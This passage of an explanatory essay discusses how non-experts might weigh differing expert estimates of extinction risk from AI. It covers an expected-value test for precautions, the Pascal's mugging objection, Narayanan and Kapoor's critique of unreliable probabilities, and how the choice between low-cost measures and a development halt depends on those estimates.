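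A non-expert who wants to be modest must also decide which experts to defer to. Superforecasters give a probability of extinction of about 0.4%, AI researchers give 5% or 10% for extinction or disempowerment, and AI safety leaders at one meeting gave 25%. Even so, all these estimates are far above Ng's one in 10 million and far below the near-certainty in the title of Yudkowsky's book. A novice who holds either extreme view needs a strong reason to think that nearly everyone else who has studied the question is wrong.

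### From a probability to a decision

A non-expert may not need to choose between 1% and 20% before deciding what society should do. Before the talk at Harvard, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, although 43% put the risk below 40%. In a July 2023 poll cited in the same study, 70% of American voters agreed too. Agreeing with such a statement is easy, but these answers show that people can differ widely about the probability and still want similar things done.

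The standard argument for precaution multiplies the probability by the harm. A precaution is worth taking if:

p × r × L > C

Here p is the probability of catastrophe, r is the share of that probability the precaution removes, L is the loss and C is the cost. Suppose a safety rule would remove a tenth of the risk that AI kills 8 billion people. If the risk is 1%, the rule saves 8 million lives on average. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, it saves about 3 million, which would still justify considerable expense. At Ng's one in 10 million, it saves 80. Disagreement between concerned experts and moderate sceptics therefore matters less to this decision than whether a few extreme sceptics are right.

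Critics answer that the same reasoning would justify acting on any speculative fear. If the imagined loss is large enough, almost any probability above zero will justify almost any precaution, so people could demand protection against hostile aliens or a physics experiment that destroys the Earth. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger persuades a man to hand over his wallet by promising him an astronomically large reward.

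One reply is that 1% is not a tiny probability, since people wear seat belts on journeys where the chance of a crash is far lower. Critics can say that the 1% exists only because a survey asked for a number and people do not like to write down many zeros. A better reply, which doesn't rely on that figure, is that someone who is 90% sure the risk is practically zero, and gives a 10% chance to the view that it is about 10%, should still act as if it were about 1%.

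Critics could repeat this calculation for any fear with a few believers, so the novice has to judge whether the believers deserve a 10% chance of being right. To do that, the novice can return to Goldman's questions about who the believers are, what they gain and whether they reached their views independently. The fear of extinction from AI does better on these tests than most speculative fears. Leading figures in the relevant science share it, some of whom have spoken against their own interests, and most researchers in the field who answer surveys do not rule it out.

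In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor reject the calculation because they think its probabilities lack a sound basis. Insurers can count past accidents, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, but nobody has a set of similar cases or a tested theory for extinction by AI. Forecasters have to rely on personal judgment, and nobody can check their skill at judging events this rare. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a democratic government should not restrict people's freedom because of a number that reasonable people can reject.

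Defenders of the estimates reply that a government has to judge the risk even if it never writes down a probability, because leaving AI companies alone is also a policy and makes sense only if the risk is low. They add that governments prepare for wars and terrorist attacks whose probabilities nobody can calculate. Narayanan and Kapoor respond by recommending policies, such as better defences against cyberattacks, that would be worthwhile over a wide range of probabilities, including zero.

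Their answer works well for measures with few downsides. Independent testing of new models and compulsory reporting of accidents would have benefits even if AI could never threaten humanity, so a novice can support them without settling on a p(doom). It works less well for a long halt to AI development, which would delay useful medicines and might let less careful developers take the lead. If it did, r could be negative, meaning the halt would increase the danger it was supposed to reduce. The difference between 0.4% and 25% matters a great deal for that kind of decision. So does the judgment of people who study governments and companies, but almost none of the surveys included them.
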